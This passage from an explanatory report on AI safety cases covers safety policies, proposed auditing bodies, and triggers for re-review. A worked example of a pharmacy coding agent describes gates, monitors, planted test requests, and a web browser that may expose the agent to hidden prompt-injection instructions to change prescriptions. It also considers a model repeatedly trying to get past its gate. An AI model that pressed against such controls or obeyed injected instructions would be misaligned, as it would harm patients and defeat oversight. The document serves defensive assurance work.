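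These documents all inform outsiders, but none requires a test on the released system for every hazard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what developers' policies have in common, including testing models at their full ability, saying when to repeat evaluations, and arranging internal and external oversight. Each company decides for itself what these elements require, so outsiders have trouble comparing two companies that both claim to follow them.

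Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a joint body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they wanted to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing before deployment, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit independent auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself or how it would divide testing with the US government's testing centre.

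Accreditation could be useful even if SAFA never tests anything. A developer that pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. A common standard would make that harder, as long as the audited companies cannot weaken it. Meta, which would probably not be covered at first, rejects the whole idea. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants each company to take responsibility for the safety of its own products.

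OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, also proposes a series of capability thresholds at which developers would have to prove that their safeguards work. To pass the first, a developer would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces.

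InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. Comparison is hard partly because models divide text differently. Suppose two models each give the same sentence a probability of one in a trillion, but one splits it into 12 pieces and the other into 24. The first has a perplexity of 10 and the second about 3.2, although they predict the sentence equally well. Perplexity also does not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, and it would not change if a developer gave the model a new tool. It might be useful for deciding when a review is due, but reviewers would still need to examine hazards.

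### When a safety case goes out of date

A safety case describes one configuration at one time. Under ISO 26262, a change to the brake's software requires a new impact analysis, and the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that, under the EU code, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report when further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk.

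Reviewing a safety case at fixed intervals is a weak safeguard on its own, because a company that changes its agent every month would make five changes between reviews. A rule that requires a review only when the network changes would have missed the UK AI Security Institute's outdated judgement about internet access, because the change was in the models. A safety case can guard against this by listing, next to each assumption, what would make it false. For example, the assumption "open internet access is acceptable" might carry the condition "for models that cannot break into a live website", and the first model that could do so would trigger a review.

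Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's specification for AI in vehicles, covers the period after release. It calls for continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. Its other subclauses address collecting field data, evaluating the risk in the field, taking countermeasures, and then retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying the AI.

Suppose drivers report that an automatic emergency brake reacts late to people with umbrellas. The carmaker collects camera images from such cases and estimates how often they could lead to a collision. Retraining the network might take months, so the carmaker first limits the system to lower speeds in rain. It then adds umbrellas to the training data. The new network needs full validation, not just a test with umbrellas, because learning to recognise umbrellas may have made it worse at recognising children. The carmaker also adds the umbrella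 problem to its hazard log, so that engineers on the next model consider it from the start.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar sequence at OpenAI. Limited use by the company's own staff of a model trained to work on its own for long periods revealed failures that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour. The episode supports releasing in stages, though staged release worked here only because staff noticed the failures while few people were using the model.

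### Indicators tied to a single claim

To notice such failures reliably, a company has to decide in advance what to measure. For driverless vehicles, UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators. Each consists of a measurement and a threshold, and belongs to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, somebody has to investigate that claim. With only a general count of complaints, nobody would know which part of the argument was affected.

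For the pharmacy's coding agent, which handles about 600 tasks a month, the indicators might be:

| Claim | Measurement | Review the claim when |
|---|---|---|
| The model stops and asks in 99% of tasks that it cannot finish within its permit | Among about 50 such tasks a month, those in which it attempts a forbidden write | It does so in three or more |
| The approver refuses 95% of oversized requests | 20 oversized requests that engineers plant each month | The approver accepts four or more |
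| The monitor suspends access within 10 seconds | A monthly drill with a dummy record | It takes longer once |
| No record changes without an approved task | A nightly comparison of the database with the permits | One record differs |

The thresholds allow for chance. An approver who refuses 95% of oversized requests would accept four or more of the 20, triggering a false alarm, in only about 1.6% of months. If the approver had grown careless and refused only 80%, the indicator would raise an alarm in 59% of months, with an 83% chance of at least one alarm within two months. To detect this sooner, the engineers would have to plant more requests, which would take more of the approver's time.

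The nightly comparison measures the harm itself, but only after a record has changed. The first measurement can give a warning while the gate is still stopping every forbidden write. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about OpenAI's guidelines. He most wanted them to count forbidden attempts as incidents even when a safeguard prevents them, but he did not find this there. Without such a rule, a company with a good gate could record no incidents for a year while its model tried harder and harder to get past it.

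### A new tool for the pharmacy's agent

Suppose the pharmacy now gives the agent a web browser to look up documentation for the software it repairs. The model, the gate and the monitor stay the same. The engineers begin with the system definition, which has changed because the agent can now exchange data with the internet. In their hazard analysis, they identify one new hazard, that patients' data leave the company, and two new causes of the existing hazard. A web page might contain hidden instructions to change prescriptions, and the browser might be able to open the internal page where staff edit them by hand.

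They then go through the existing claims:

| Claim | Effect of the browser | What the engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach the database only through the gate | It may reach the staff's editing page | Try to open every internal address from the browser |
| The gate rejects every write outside the permit | None | Keep the old result and confirm the installed version |
| The model stops and asks | A web page may tell it to continue | Repeat the test with hidden instructions in the pages |
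| The monitor suspends access within 10 seconds | It watches the database, not outgoing traffic | Keep the old result, then write and test a requirement for outgoing data |
| The approver refuses oversized requests | Requests may now include websites | Repeat the test with requests for unnecessary sites |
| The assembled system changes only approved records | Any of the effects above | Repeat all five tests of the assembly |
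| Staff can use the agent safely in real work | They may give it new kinds of task | Run another trial |

Everything except the gate needs a new test, and the gate's old result is no longer enough if the browser offers a way around it. Testing only the new component, the browser, would check that it loads pages correctly, which is irrelevant to every claim in the table.

The engineers can shorten the list by giving the agent less access. If they store a copy of the documentation inside the company and let the agent only read it, the agent cannot use it to send patients' data anywhere or to open the editing page. They still have to test the server that holds the copy, and they have to test for hidden instructions, which the copy may contain. OpenAI's guidelines include an internet cache, a store of this kind, among the services that developers should attack before they rely on them.

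The full set of trials is harder to repeat. The pharmacy needed 21,600 clean trials to show that the agent makes at most one unapproved change a year. If its supplier replaces the model every month, the engineers can complete only 6,000 trials, at 200 a day, before the next version arrives. If all 6,000 are clean, they support a limit of one failure in 2,000 tasks, or 3.6 unapproved changes a year. The pharmacy can skip most updates, find a way to run more than three times as many trials a day, or base the claim on the gate and the absence of other routes to the database, both of which its engineers can recheck in a few days.
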